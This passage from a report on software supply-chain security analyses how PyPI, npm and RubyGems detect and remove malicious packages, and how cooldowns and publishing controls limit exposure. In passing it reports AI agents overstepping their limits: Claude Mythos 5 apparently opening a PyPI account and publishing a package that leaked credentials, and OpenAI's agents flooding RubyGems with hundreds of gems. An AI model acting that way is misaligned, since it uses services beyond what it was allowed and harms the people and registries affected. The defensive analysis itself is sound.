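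PyPI relies more on outsiders. It automatically flags new project names that look like typosquatting, but security researchers and companies do much of the scanning for malicious code. They download and test new releases as they appear, which is why security vendors' machines ran Claude Mythos 5's package so soon after the upload. Outside companies matter on npm too, where at least four analysed the flood of August 2026. Much less public detail is available about npm's own scanning.

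Registries could remove packages faster if they let scanners do it without human approval. The main obstacle is false alarms. Haught reports that about 95% of the gems RubyGems' software flags are legitimate, so a reviewer clears roughly 19 gems for each malicious one.

Scanning a registry is hard partly because malware is such a tiny share of uploads that even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than detections. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a scanner tuned to wrongly flag only 0.1% of harmless packages. Its developers ran it on 91,949 packages from PyPI over 37 days, or about 2,500 a day. Each day it found about 2.5 malicious packages and raised two false alarms. An error rate of 1% would have produced about 25 false alarms a day. A company that scans only the packages it uses can tolerate a much more sensitive scanner. For a large software company that used 1,596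 packages, the developers set the error rate to 10%, and the security team had to check only 1.24 false alarms a day.

### Reports, quarantine and removal

Until 2024, PyPI asked people to report malware by email. It then added a "Report project as malware" button, which only logged-in users can see (*Malware Reporting Evolved*, 2024). PyPI also let selected researchers, whom it calls observers, submit reports directly from their own software.

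Before quarantine, an administrator's main tool for dealing with a reported package was deleting the project. Because deletion was final, the administrator had to be sure first, and the malware stayed available in the meantime. With quarantine, an administrator can block a suspect package at once and examine it later. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) explains that the controls had to be simple enough to use on a phone, because administrators often deal with malware at night, at weekends and on holidays.

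PyPI began using quarantine in August 2024 and had quarantined about 140 projects by the end of that year. It removed all but one of them. That project had broken the rules by obscuring its code, and PyPI released it after the owner fixed the problem. PyPI made so few mistakes that it could probably have quarantined projects on weaker evidence.

The next step was to quarantine some packages without waiting for an administrator. One idea in 2024 was to quarantine a project once two observers, or one observer and one ordinary user, had reported it. PyPI has since built a similar system, which gives extra weight to reports from trusted people and quarantines a project when its reports carry enough weight. The system stopped the malicious Telnyx releases in March 2026, but the quarantine came 1 hour and 57 minutes after the first report. An automatic quarantine presumably still has to wait until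 enough people report the package.

After quarantine, an administrator reviews the code, usually removes the project and often prohibits its name. npm replaces a removed package with a placeholder that it controls. Churilov found 13 such placeholders among the npm names that the five models suggested. Anyone who follows a model's advice to install one of them gets a harmless package, so placeholders are a particularly good remedy for slopsquatting.

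At RubyGems, a security engineer confirms that a flagged gem is malicious, consults a colleague if there is any doubt, and then removes it. The team also blocks some suspicious names in advance. The human steps can take longer than detection. On 20 July 2025, RubyGems' software flagged a group of gems that stole social media credentials, and the team confirmed the malicious behaviour the same day. It removed nearly all of them between 23 and 28 July. On 7 August, Socket told RubyGems about 16 more gems from related accounts. Haught presents the episode as the system working as intended, which is fair for detection, but known malware stayed up for at least three days.

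### Container images

Neither Docker Hub nor GitHub's container registry appears to publish figures for how quickly it finds or removes malicious images. In the best-documented case of 2026, the response depended on the owner of the images, not the registries.

On 21 October, an attacker used LiteLLM's own release system to publish a malicious version on PyPI and as container images. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) dates the publication to about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00, and the PyPI release was frozen by 13:23. The images stayed up about an hour longer, until 14:20, because it was still early morning at the company and it had to wake the people with access to its Docker account. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that until then, the tags "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable"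 pointed to malicious images on both container registries.

### Public advisories

People who have already installed a package can learn from a public advisory that they need to act. Security companies, researchers and registry staff contribute advisories to databases such as OSV, and the time before one appears varies widely. OSV's record for Claude Mythos 5's package is timestamped 16 minutes after the project was created. The package evidently had a scan verdict within its first hour, although StepSecurity has argued that no package an hour old has one.

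On 19 May 2026, an attacker published three malicious releases of durabletask, a Microsoft package, within 35 minutes. OSV's advisory on them, *PYSEC-2026-207* (2026), appeared three weeks later, on 9 June. An OSV record can also combine findings from different sources, as *MAL-2026-2725* (2026) does for a malicious npm package. The security company ReversingLabs made its finding on 16 April, and Amazon's scanner added another a week later.

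Some advisories also contain little information. OSV's *MAL-2026-8159* (2026) covers a Ruby gem whose name begins with "oai", as do the names of hundreds of gems that OpenAI's agents published. It gives the gem's name and version but no description of what the gem did. The record dates from 7 July, 19 days after the last batch that Kitts and colleagues attribute to those agents. An advisory's date is therefore a poor guide to when a registry removed the package.

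### When the clock starts

According to PyPI's account of the Telnyx attack, the malicious releases were live for 1 hour and 45 minutes before anyone reported them. PyPI stopped them just under two hours after the first report, so they were available for 3 hours and 42 minutes in total. The time from the first report is a fair measure of how well PyPI's staff and systems respond, but the total time is what matters to someone who ran an install that day.

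The time from upload to removal can be years longer than the time from report to removal. *CHASE* (2026) describes a package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service. It sat on PyPI from March 2021 until researchers discovered it in November 2024, by which time people or machines had downloaded it 37,100 times. If PyPI removed it within an hour of the report, the case would count as a one-hour response. The case predates most of PyPI's current defences, but a similar discovery would be counted the same way in the current statistics.

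PyPI also calculates its percentages from reports, and a single package can attract many. It received 13 reports about LiteLLM in March. If PyPI counts each one separately, popular packages, which are the most urgent, influence the result far more than obscure packages with one report each.

Neither measure includes malware that nobody has found. Haught estimates that the RubyGems team detects 70 to 80% of malicious packages before anyone reports them, but this too can only be a share of the malicious packages that somebody eventually found.

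It is unclear whether PyPI still responds to malware reports as quickly as it did in 2025. People created more than 130,000 projects on PyPI that year, or about 360 a day. By the time of the LiteLLM and Telnyx report, PyPI put the rate at 700 to 800 a day. *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)* (Larson, 2026) lists more than 900 new projects a day and over 2,800 malware reports since the previous year's conference. The same full-time engineer, Mike Fiedler, still handles malware with a few volunteers and outside reporters. PyPI hasn't yet published response times for 2026, and npm and RubyGems do not seem to publish comparable statistics.

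### What researchers find on PyPI

Academic studies are a useful check on the registries' figures because researchers can scan every package, including those nobody has reported. *MalGuard* (2025) examined all 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI over about five weeks from December 2024. Its scanner flagged 144, and reviewers confirmed that 113 were malicious, about one in 570 uploads. PyPI removed 109 of these after the researchers reported them.

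A later study, *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026), reported 219 newly discovered malicious packages to PyPI, which confirmed and removed all of them. The packages were downloaded 39,420 times over three months, an average of 180 each. Mirrors and scanners probably made many of those downloads, as they do for other obscure packages. Still, the total shows that malware can circulate for weeks without appearing in any response-time statistic.

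The study also scanned the main mirrors of PyPI and found more than 4,500 malicious packages there, in 7,200 versions. Most had presumably been copied from PyPI and stayed on the mirrors after PyPI removed them. Someone who installs from a mirror may get a malicious package long after PyPI has quarantined it, and PyPI's figures would not include that exposure.

These scans are a better guide to how much malware gets past existing checks than to how long it survives. Lifespans are hard to study because registries delete the evidence. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) examines 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026 in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious releases of existing packages. The registries no longer served any of those releases, so the researchers reconstructed removal times from advisories and incident reports and marked the values they had inferred. The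 sample also includes only attacks that somebody discovered and wrote up in detail.

### The agent-framework compromise

On 17 November 2026, someone published two malicious releases of agent-framework, Microsoft's Python toolkit for building AI agents. The malware ran whenever Python started on an affected machine, even if no program used the package. It collected passwords, keys and tokens, especially for Microsoft's Azure cloud service and for the systems that companies use to build software. According to Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*, the package is normally downloaded about 190,000 times a month.

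KIberblick's *agent-framework auf PyPI kompromittiert* (2026), a German news report, gives the most precise times, which come from StepSecurity. Version 1.26.1 appeared at 20:35 UTC, and PyPI quarantined it at 21:06. At 21:08 the attacker uploaded version 1.26.2, which PyPI blocked at 21:16. The first release was live for 31 minutes and the second for eight. Aikido puts the end at roughly 21:20.

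PyPI most likely blocked only version 1.26.1 after the first upload, because the attacker was able to upload again two minutes after the quarantine. Under the original 2024 design, quarantine froze a whole project, including new uploads, so the second upload should have been impossible. PyPI had considered quarantining individual releases, but put this off because it expected to need it only rarely. Blocking a single version kept the older ones available to legitimate users, but it left the attacker's access intact.

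Nobody has confirmed how the attacker got in. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), an analysis for the security company Wiz, found no trace of the malicious releases in the project's public source code. Microsoft normally publishes each version in two file formats alongside a companion package, but version 1.26.1 came in only one format and depended on the previous version of the companion. The attacker probably built it elsewhere and uploaded it directly with a valid publishing credential. StepSecurity reported that a newly created account had joined the project as a maintainer shortly before, but KIberblick found no other source for this. Microsoft had made no public statement by 18 November.

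The damage was probably modest for such a widely used package. At its average rate, agent-framework gets about 180 downloads in 41 minutes, and some of those would have been for older versions. The attacker collected the stolen data through a free web service, which Read found had captured at most 50 submissions. The malware could send a submission each time Python started, so they may have come from fewer than 50 machines.

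A single submission can contain working credentials for a company's cloud account. According to KIberblick, some of the stolen Azure tokens could remain valid for up to 24 hours. A user looking for the malware would have started it again by running an ordinary Python command to check the installed version.

### How long the 2026 packages were live

The table gives times from publication wherever the sources allow it. The guardrails-ai figure has the weakest source, a short entry in a vulnerability database, Vulners' *PT-2026-41973*. Hakan took the figure for mlflow-ui, Claude Mythos 5's package, from PyPI's log.

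| Case | Registry | Time live | Who found it | What came down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | PyPI | 2 h 32 min | Users, in 13 reports | Malicious releases |
| Telnyx, March | PyPI | 3 h 42 min | Trusted reporters | Malicious releases |
| OpenAI agents' gems, May | RubyGems | No figure | Apparently RubyGems' staff | More than 500 packages |
| guardrails-ai | PyPI | About 2 h | Security researchers | One release |
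| mlflow-ui, July | PyPI | 18 min | PyPI's systems or an outside expert | The whole project |
| LiteLLM, October | PyPI | About 1 h 43 min | No public account | One release |
| LiteLLM, October | Docker Hub and GitHub | About 2 h 40 min | No public account | Images under four tags |
| agent-framework 1.26.1, November | PyPI | 31 min | No public account | One release |
| agent-framework 1.26.2, November | PyPI | 8 min | No public account | One release |

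The PyPI times range from eight minutes to under four hours, but that range isn't a reliable guide to how long malware normally stays on PyPI. These cases became well known partly because people noticed them quickly, and they include few of the ordinary malicious packages that make up most of what PyPI removes.

### New names and trusted projects

Most malware on PyPI arrives as a new project, often under a name that resembles a popular one. Once someone finds it, an administrator can easily remove the whole project, since no legitimate user depends on any version. Finding it is harder because few people install the package and have a chance to notice anything odd, so discovery depends mainly on scanners. Slopsquatted packages and those that agents publish under new names are in this group.

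A malicious release of a trusted project reaches far more machines than a malicious new package does, but far more people are watching for problems. Developers notice when something breaks, security companies watch popular packages closely, and the real maintainers can confirm that they did not publish the release. Removal takes more care, because the project's earlier versions are usually safe and other software depends on them. A four-hour response may be adequate for a new package with few downloads but far too slow for a widely used one like LiteLLM.

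*A Difference Without a Distinction* treats an npm package as the victim of an attack only if at least three versions with no malware advisory appeared 30 days or more before the first malicious one. This rule excludes packages whose owners published malware from the start, but it can still misclassify a package whose owner publishes harmless versions for months before adding malware.

### Packages that scanners may leave alone

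Counts of malicious packages vary so widely that they can't all be measuring the same thing. Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026) reports that ReversingLabs found just over 10,000 across the main registries in 2025. Only 891 of them were on PyPI, down from 1,575 in 2024. SC Media's *Open source malware surges in 2025* gives Sonatype's total for the same year as more than 454,600. One account published over 150,000 of those within days, about 15 times ReversingLabs' entire count. A registry's performance therefore looks very different depending on whether such bulk uploads are counted.

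Scanners can mistake harmless packages for dangerous ones. Of the 31 false alarms in *MalGuard*, 25 were demonstrations that users had uploaded as tests, and six were pranks, including one that displayed the words "Crazy Thursday". The researchers still reported the pranks to PyPI. Databases also include some packages that did little harm. OSV's *MAL-2026-2831* (2026) lists a package as malicious although it only sent a signal that it had been installed. The record categorizes it as "PROBABLY_PENTEST", meaning it was probably part of a security test.

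An empty package under an invented name gives a scanner nothing to detect. Lanyado's "huggingface-cli" collected thousands of downloads over three months and did nothing that would normally get it removed. Churilov found another empty package registered under an invented name, whose publisher described it as a name reservation. Registries can reasonably leave such packages alone, but a clean scan doesn't guarantee that the next release will be safe. *CHASE* notes that some packages start out benign and become malicious through an update.

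Most of the packages from OpenAI's agents fell between junk and malware. A gem full of council agendas is unlikely to hurt anyone who installs it, and a scanner looking for stolen passwords might not flag it. The agents had been publishing for a week before RubyGems closed registration. By then they were uploading dozens of packages an hour, which is much easier to notice than one strange gem.

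## Who installs a package before it is removed

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026, while Claude Mythos 5's package ran on 15 systems. These figures don't reliably measure the number of victims. A registry records only requests for a file, which often come from mirrors, scanners or build servers (machines that assemble and test software automatically).

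### What a download count contains

npm counts a download whenever its servers successfully send out a package file. npm's *numeric precision matters*, an older post, explains that the total therefore includes build servers, mirrors and robots that download every package to analyse it. A build server that starts from a blank disk each time will download the same release over and over.

Caches, by contrast, lower the download count. A package manager usually keeps a copy of what it downloads, so a repeat install on the same machine doesn't reach the registry. PyPI does not display download counts, and the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* lists caches, mirrors and scripts that inflate the numbers among the reasons.

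PyPI publishes a log of every download, with the time, the version and the program that requested the file. Anyone can use it to tell pip downloads from those made by bandersnatch, the usual tool for running a mirror, but not to tell which pip downloads came from people, because build servers and scanners use pip too.

Automated copying can account for more of a small package's downloads than real use does. *PyPI in the face*, a talk about download statistics, breaks down the downloads of skore, a fairly new data-science package. In March 2025, pip and uv (a newer Python package manager) together accounted for 29% of the 2,214 downloads listed, and bandersnatch, a mirroring tool, made more than either of them. By June, the combined share of pip and uv had risen to 72%.

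A new package gets downloads within minutes because mirrors fetch every version they don't already have. PyPI Stats, a site that charts PyPI's download log, warns package owners to expect many more mirror downloads on release days. Mirrors only store the file, but scanners often install the package to see what it does, so they are likely to be the first machines to run its code.

### Estimating installs of a popular package

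For a package already in wide use, three numbers give a rough estimate:

installs ≈ downloads per hour × hours live × share of installs that take the newest release

The last term is there because anyone who has pinned an older version doesn't receive the new one.

LiteLLM is one example, although human attackers, not agents, published its malicious releases on 24 March 2026. Programs use it to send requests to many companies' language models. Okta (2026), which sells identity software, reported 96 million downloads in the previous month, or about 131,500 an hour over an average month of about 730 hours. At that rate, there would be about 263,000 downloads in two hours and about 704,000 in Okta's window of 10:39 to 16:00 UTC, before any allowance for pinning.

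The estimate depends heavily on the time window used, and the published windows differ by a factor of eight. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) said the releases were live for about 40 minutes, but warned anyone who had installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00. FutureSearch, whose engineer had installed the malware, gave a figure of 46 minutes, ending at 11:25, in *LiteLLM Hack*. In FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack*, however, the same engineer downloads a fresh malicious copy from PyPI at 11:58.

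PyPI's own report puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours and 32 minutes. It gives only durations, but counting from the upload at 10:39 puts the first alert to PyPI at 11:58, the minute the engineer emailed, and the quarantine at about 13:11. The later time in LiteLLM's warning, 16:00, was most likely a safety margin.

| Window | Length | Downloads if nobody had pinned |
|---|---|---|
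| LiteLLM's "about 40 minutes" | 40 min | 88,000 |
| FutureSearch | 46 min | 101,000 |
| PyPI | 2 h 32 min | 333,000 |
| Okta, and LiteLLM's warning | 5 h 21 min | 704,000 |

PyPI's count of 119,000 is 36% of the 333,000 in the table. PyPI used a lower download rate, about 1,700 a minute, and concluded that 40 to 50% of installs were unpinned and took the latest version. Both shares were calculated from the count, so the formula's agreement with the count doesn't test the formula. But guessing a share anywhere from a quarter to three quarters would have given 80,000 to 250,000, which is close enough to show how urgent the problem was.

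FutureSearch's count of 46,996 downloads covers only 46 minutes, so it is consistent with PyPI's larger total. Few of those downloads came from mirrors, since pip and uv made almost 99% of the 32,464 downloads of version 1.82.8.

Some of those downloads never led to the malware running. According to FutureSearch's analysis, the malware in LiteLLM 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started, but in 1.82.7, which made up 31% of the early downloads, it ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy component. But a single download can infect many machines if a company stores the package on its own server and its machines install that copy.

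FutureSearch also found that 88% of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend directly on LiteLLM would have allowed a malicious version. The share of installs that received one was far lower, because a project's lockfile can keep it on an older version of LiteLLM even if its version requirements allow the newest. The lockfile doesn't protect people who install that project as a library, since the package manager chooses versions afresh for them.

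The malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026 was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to figures from Wiz in Martin (2026), *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. It was on PyPI for 1 hour and 43 minutes, which works out to about 475 downloads a minute, compared with 780 a minute in March. The rate may have been lower because more users had pinned or delayed their installs by October, or because LiteLLM's ordinary traffic had changed.

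### An unknown name

The formula doesn't help much with a new name, which has no established download rate to put into it. Most early downloads are automated and soon tail off, as they did for Eriksen's react-codeshift. An extra hour online may add almost nothing to an obscure package's count, whereas each extra minute that LiteLLM stayed up in March meant hundreds more downloads. Names that models keep recommending, such as Lanyado's "huggingface-cli", are the exception.

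The number of installs is a poor guide to the harm from a new package, because even a few installs can do serious damage, as the leaked database credentials in the Claude Mythos 5 case showed. The likely installers are companies that deliberately run untrusted code to scan it. A scanner should be a safe place to run malware, but it isn't if its operator leaves secrets on it.

### What outlives removal

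Corgea (2026), a security company, points out that LiteLLM 1.82.8 could keep stealing secrets after PyPI had removed it, because it ran each time Python started. Investigators who looked only for installs made before the removal would learn where the malware had arrived, but not how long it had kept running.

Stolen credentials keep working until someone cancels them. In August 2026, a large collection of credentials from the March attacks became public, and TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reported that some still worked nearly five months after the theft. Martin reports that in October, the thieves were trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload to see which AI models the accounts could use. PyPI had stopped serving the release less than three hours before that.

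According to Wang, the October attack began with a master key that LiteLLM's staff had accidentally published in May. They quickly removed the file containing it from public view and noted that the key needed cancelling, but nobody cancelled it, and an attacker used it on 10 October.

eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* gives CloudSEK's estimate that the attack may have exposed 434,000 automated build pipelines. It also says that the archive leaked in August held 433,909 files, of which 118,829 were dumps from build machines. The estimate may simply be the total file count, rounded. Corgea also warns that the archive covers a wider campaign, including the earlier attack on the Trivy scanner, so it can't be used to count LiteLLM installs.

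Copies of a package can also remain in local caches. After the FutureSearch engineer's laptop froze and restarted, Claude Code found the malicious file in two places in uv's cache. The engineer had it deleted, then reopened a code editor that depended on LiteLLM, and the package ran again. PyPI may still have been serving the release then, so the second run could have come from a fresh download. Either way, deleting the file was not enough, because whatever had requested it had not been changed.

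Container images preserve a bad release particularly well because they are meant to stay the same. LiteLLM warned in March that any image built with an unpinned copy of its package while the malicious release was available could contain the malware. Its official image was unaffected because it pinned its dependencies. In October the official images were malicious too, as Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) reported that day.

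References in code and documents are the least visible remnant of a deleted package. They all stay in place, including copied instructions to run react-codeshift. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) discusses a related demonstration from January 2026, in which a script for an agent named a package without pinning its version. The script could pass a review and later run different code because the package had changed since. Pinning the version would have prevented this with almost no effort. But an author can only pin a package that exists, so an invented name has to be removed from the document.

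### Pinning and release-age delays

Pinning would have protected any project that already used a safe version of LiteLLM. PyPI recommends pinning with a lockfile that includes checksums. The protection ends when someone updates the lockfile, because the package manager may then select a newer version published only minutes earlier.

A release-age delay, often called a cooldown, covers that moment. The package manager ignores any release younger than a chosen age and installs the newest one that is old enough. Unlike pinning, the delay also offers some protection against slopsquatting. If an attacker registered an invented name yesterday, a machine with a three-day delay has no release old enough to install, but the delay would not stop an attacker who registered the name months ago.

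The setting has spread quickly. According to Willison, the JavaScript tools pnpm and Yarn added it in September 2025, uv added it that December, and pip and npm added it early in 2026. Ruby's Bundler followed in June. GitHub's Dependabot now waits three days by default before proposing an update to a project's dependencies, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026).

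Waiting three days to install a new release would have been long enough to avoid most of the well-known attacks. Every malicious PyPI release in the previous section's table was removed within four hours. On npm, Datadog Security Labs reports that the malicious versions of axios, a popular JavaScript package, were discovered about three hours after their release in March 2026. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 incidents since 2018 and concludes that a delay could have filtered out most of the short-lived releases. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that William Woodruff, who co-wrote the proposal to restrict deletion on PyPI, looked at ten attacks and estimated that waiting a week would cut exposure by 80 to 90%.

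These estimates share that table's bias towards quickly discovered attacks, so they are probably too high for malware in general. A delay would not have protected users from the credential-stealing package that stayed on PyPI for more than three years. The estimates are more convincing for popular packages, which can be downloaded 100,000 times in a few hours.

After the axios attack, OpenAI began adding a minimum release age and other protections to its machines. In May 2026, before the new settings had reached everyone, two employees' devices were infected with malware from a compromised release of TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the updated settings would have prevented the download.

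The malware on the two infected devices stole a limited amount of credential material from internal code repositories that the two employees could reach. Those repositories also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI. The company found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, but it replaced them as a precaution, so everyone who used its macOS apps had to update by 12 June.

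A delay can also fail without anyone noticing:

- Bundler's version holds back a release only if the server supplies its publication date. Shibata (2026), in *Cool down before you install*, explains that releases without a date stay installable, which includes those on some older and private servers.
- Nesbitt (2026), in *Package Manager Trends*, mentions an attack in which an old copy of pnpm had ignored the setting. The newest versions of npm and pnpm stop with an error if they don't recognise a setting.
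- One project had typed "default" where Dependabot expected "default-days", and so had no delay at all. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) came across it while compiling *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*.

A delay set for one project also doesn't cover installs outside it, so PyPI advises setting it for the whole machine. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a company that went further by putting a server between itself and the public registries to enforce a seven-day wait on Python and JavaScript packages. The server blocked 71 downloads in its first twelve days. The ones Jurković checked were all ordinary releases, so the immediate effect was about six minor interruptions a day, while the wait protects against an attack that may come once or twice a year.

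### When a fix is urgent

Waiting is a more serious problem when the new release fixes a security flaw, because attackers can study the fix to learn how the flaw works while those who are waiting remain vulnerable. Pinning has the same drawback, but with no set end date.

Most tools deal with this by making exceptions. Dependabot still proposes security updates immediately, and the Ruby, Python and JavaScript tools let users shorten or switch off the delay. Nesbitt reports that Dependabot, Renovate (a competitor to Dependabot) and Hex (the package manager for Elixir and Erlang) can lift the delay when someone publishes an advisory about the older version.

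<br>

Such an exception works only if there is an advisory. A commenter on Brockmeier's article, roc, argued that language models can now quickly tell whether a change fixes a security flaw and write an attack that exploits it, so waiting to install a fix released without an advisory could be dangerous. Roc also objected that if maintainers could declare their own releases urgent, an attacker who had taken over the project could too. In reply to a similar worry, another commenter said an attacker might not want the attention a public advisory brings.

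For most projects, a three-day delay before installing new releases, with an automatic exception for security updates, seems worthwhile. Many reported flaws don't affect a given system, whereas malware that steals credentials on installation works almost anywhere. But operators of a public website that runs the vulnerable code need to watch for advisories themselves and be ready to override the delay.

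### If everyone waits

A delay protects people only if somebody finds the malware in the meantime. Paterson (2026), in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that people who wait use everyone else as unpaid testers. Others asked Woodruff whether malware might go unnoticed for three days if everybody waited three days.

Replying to Paterson's essay in carlana's discussion thread, Woodruff said that security companies find most of these attacks and have a commercial reason to check new releases immediately. Woodruff gave LiteLLM as an example of an attack that scanning companies had detected without needing victims.

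LiteLLM is a poor example of detection by scanners, because at least one victim was among the first to report the malware. PyPI received its first report in the same minute as an email from an engineer at FutureSearch, who had noticed the malware only because a bug in it started 11,000 processes and froze the laptop. PyPI also describes the 13 reports it received as coming from concerned users, though scanners may have flagged the release independently.

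The evidence better supports Woodruff's broader point. Trusted reporters triggered the quarantine of Telnyx, and Haught estimates that RubyGems detects most malicious gems before anyone reports them. A three-day delay also gives scanners three days to find what a victim might have found in two hours. But if everyone waited, the delay would postpone, without preventing, attacks that scanners miss and only users notice.

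Waiting is also far from universal. Tanaka and colleagues found that only 135 of 1,462 popular GitHub projects that used Dependabot had set a delay by the end of April 2026. Dependabot's new default will have raised that number a great deal, but it covers only the updates that Dependabot proposes, not packages that someone installs by typing a command.

Paterson would rather have the registry impose the delay. With an upload queue, the registry would accept a release, let scanners and volunteers examine it, and make it available to everyone else a few days later. Nobody would have to configure anything, and maintainers would hear about a release they had not authorised before it reached their users. Debian, a version of Linux, already holds packages for two to ten days before they enter its "testing" collection. Woodruff agreed that a queue would be better, but thought it would be hard to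 take instant publication away from people who are used to it. Programmers who maintain several connected packages would have to wait for each one in turn, and urgent fixes would still need a way to bypass the queue.

A queue would make a mistaken publication much easier to undo, because few copies would exist when the owner or the registry withdrew it. If Anthropic is right that the 15 systems that installed Claude Mythos 5's package all belonged to security vendors, a queue would not have kept the package off them, because it would give security vendors early access.

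## Controls on accounts and publishing credentials

Paterson's upload queue would delay every release, whoever published it. Registries have put more effort into checking who is publishing. Their controls have made it harder to publish with somebody else's credentials, but most do nothing to stop an agent that opens its own account, as Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's agents did.

### Two-factor authentication

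PyPI has required two-factor authentication for publishing since the beginning of 2024. The second factor is usually a code from an app or a hardware key, and it stops someone who has only stolen a password. PyPI recommends hardware keys because they resist phishing: they won't work on a fake login page, where people can be tricked into typing a code. npm has been phasing out app codes in favour of hardware keys, according to Socket. Shibata lists mandatory two-factor authentication among RubyGems' existing defences. GitHub's container registry relies on the user's GitHub account.

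Two-factor authentication normally doesn't protect against a stolen upload token, because a program can upload with the token alone. PyPI had required two-factor authentication for two years when attackers used a stolen token to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM and Telnyx.

npm is closing this gap slowly. It still has tokens that owners can configure to skip two-factor authentication. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that these tokens would lose their power to change passwords, maintainers and other account settings in early August 2026, and their power to publish directly around January 2027. After that, they will only be able to submit a release for a person to approve.

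An attacker can also take over an account by resetting its second factor. Since June 2026, npm has made high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code. GitHub says this gives the real owner time to respond.

These controls do not show that an account belongs to a person. Authenticator app codes are calculated from a stored secret, and a program can do that calculation as easily as a phone can. PyPI requires a second factor, so Claude Mythos 5 must have set one up for the account it opened.

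### Narrower and shorter-lived tokens

A thief or an agent with a token limited to one project can publish a bad release of that project, but can't change the owner's other projects or register a new name. An account-wide token allows all of this. PyPI offers both kinds, and its project tokens are an easy precaution for anyone who has to keep a token on a working machine.

An expiry date limits how long a leaked token is dangerous. PyPI's tokens are long-lived, so a thief can use one long after stealing it. GitHub, which runs npm, chose to restrict npm's long-lived tokens after a self-replicating worm called Shai-Hulud compromised 195 packages in September 2025. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* described a plan for npm tokens that would expire after seven days. The final limit seems to be longer. In May 2026, *NPM registry sets stage for more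 secure package publishing* reported that npm had abolished its old long-lived tokens and that developers disliked replacing the new ones every 90 days or less.

Even a 90-day expiry would have disabled LiteLLM's leaked master key by the end of August, before an attacker used it in October. But expiry does little against automated malware, which can use a stolen token within seconds.

### Trusted Publishing

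Trusted Publishing removes the need for a stored token, so there is no publishing credential on a developer's laptop for malware or an agent to find. The package's owner tells the registry which code repository and workflow (a script that a service such as GitHub runs automatically) may publish it. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token, which the registry exchanges for a publishing credential that expires within minutes (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*).

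npm has offered Trusted Publishing since July 2025. GitHub names PyPI, RubyGems and the registries for .NET and Rust as supporting it too, but no container registry. GitHub's own container registry accepts a temporary token that GitHub issues for each workflow run, which has much the same effect.

Turning on Trusted Publishing does not turn off the older, less safe ways to publish. npm keeps accepting tokens for a package until its owner chooses a separate setting that refuses them.

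Trusted Publishing on npm also doesn't cover a package's first release, so someone has to publish that version another way. Bahmutov (2026) points out in *How To Publish To NPM From GitHub Actions* that the package must already exist before its owner can set up the scheme, and the May article on npm describes the same gap. This is a minor nuisance for an established developer, but it means the control never applies to an account created to publish one new package.

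### Signed provenance

Provenance is a signed record of where and how someone built a release. npm creates it automatically when a public package is published from a public repository using Trusted Publishing on GitHub or GitLab. It does not do this for CircleCI, another build service. PyPI has a similar system called digital attestations.

The record is most useful for spotting releases that lack it. If a project has always published from its own workflow and a new release lacks the usual record, an attacker may have published it from somewhere else with a stolen token. GitHub reports that people in the open-source community already check for this. The check would suit a case like agent-framework, where an attacker probably built the malicious releases elsewhere and uploaded them directly.

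However, a valid provenance record does not show whether the code is safe. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a compromised npm package that had valid provenance. Such a record can even increase the risk if users treat it as evidence that the code is safe.

Some developers want authors to sign their packages personally, with keys that the registry and the build service don't hold. According to InfoQ (2026), GitHub has chosen controls that require no effort from maintainers, and requests for author signatures have failed for a decade on the grounds that signing would put contributors off. A personal signature would help when an attacker controls the pipeline but not the author's key. It would tell users nothing about a new author, because anyone can create a key.

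### Approval of a staged release

npm introduced staged publishing in May 2026 (GitHub, *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm*, 2026). An uploaded release now waits in a queue until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. An automated system can still build and upload the release but can't make it installable, because approval always requires a person's login and npm won't accept a workflow's short-lived credential for it.

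GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) explains that maintainers now can't approve a release until npm has scanned it for malware. New Trusted Publishing setups can only stage releases unless the owner also allows direct publishing. Setups from before 3 September 2026 are unchanged, so projects that already published directly will continue to do so until someone changes the setting.

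PyPI recommends a similar optional check on GitHub, where a project can require someone to approve the publishing step before the workflow sends anything to PyPI. InfoQ notes that npm's moderate protections apply automatically, while the strongest, staged publishing and Trusted Publishing, are still opt-in and unevenly adopted.

The value of approval depends on how carefully the maintainer reviews each package. npm is gradually introducing batch approval, which lets a maintainer approve up to 100 packages with a single two-factor check. This is a sensible convenience for someone who maintains many related packages, but anyone approving 100 packages at once is unlikely to read them all properly first.

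Staging also doesn't protect unclaimed names. When someone stages a package that doesn't exist yet, npm immediately publishes a placeholder under that name, and only the contents wait for approval. An agent allowed to stage but not to publish could still take an invented name, although nobody who installed the placeholder would get the agent's code.

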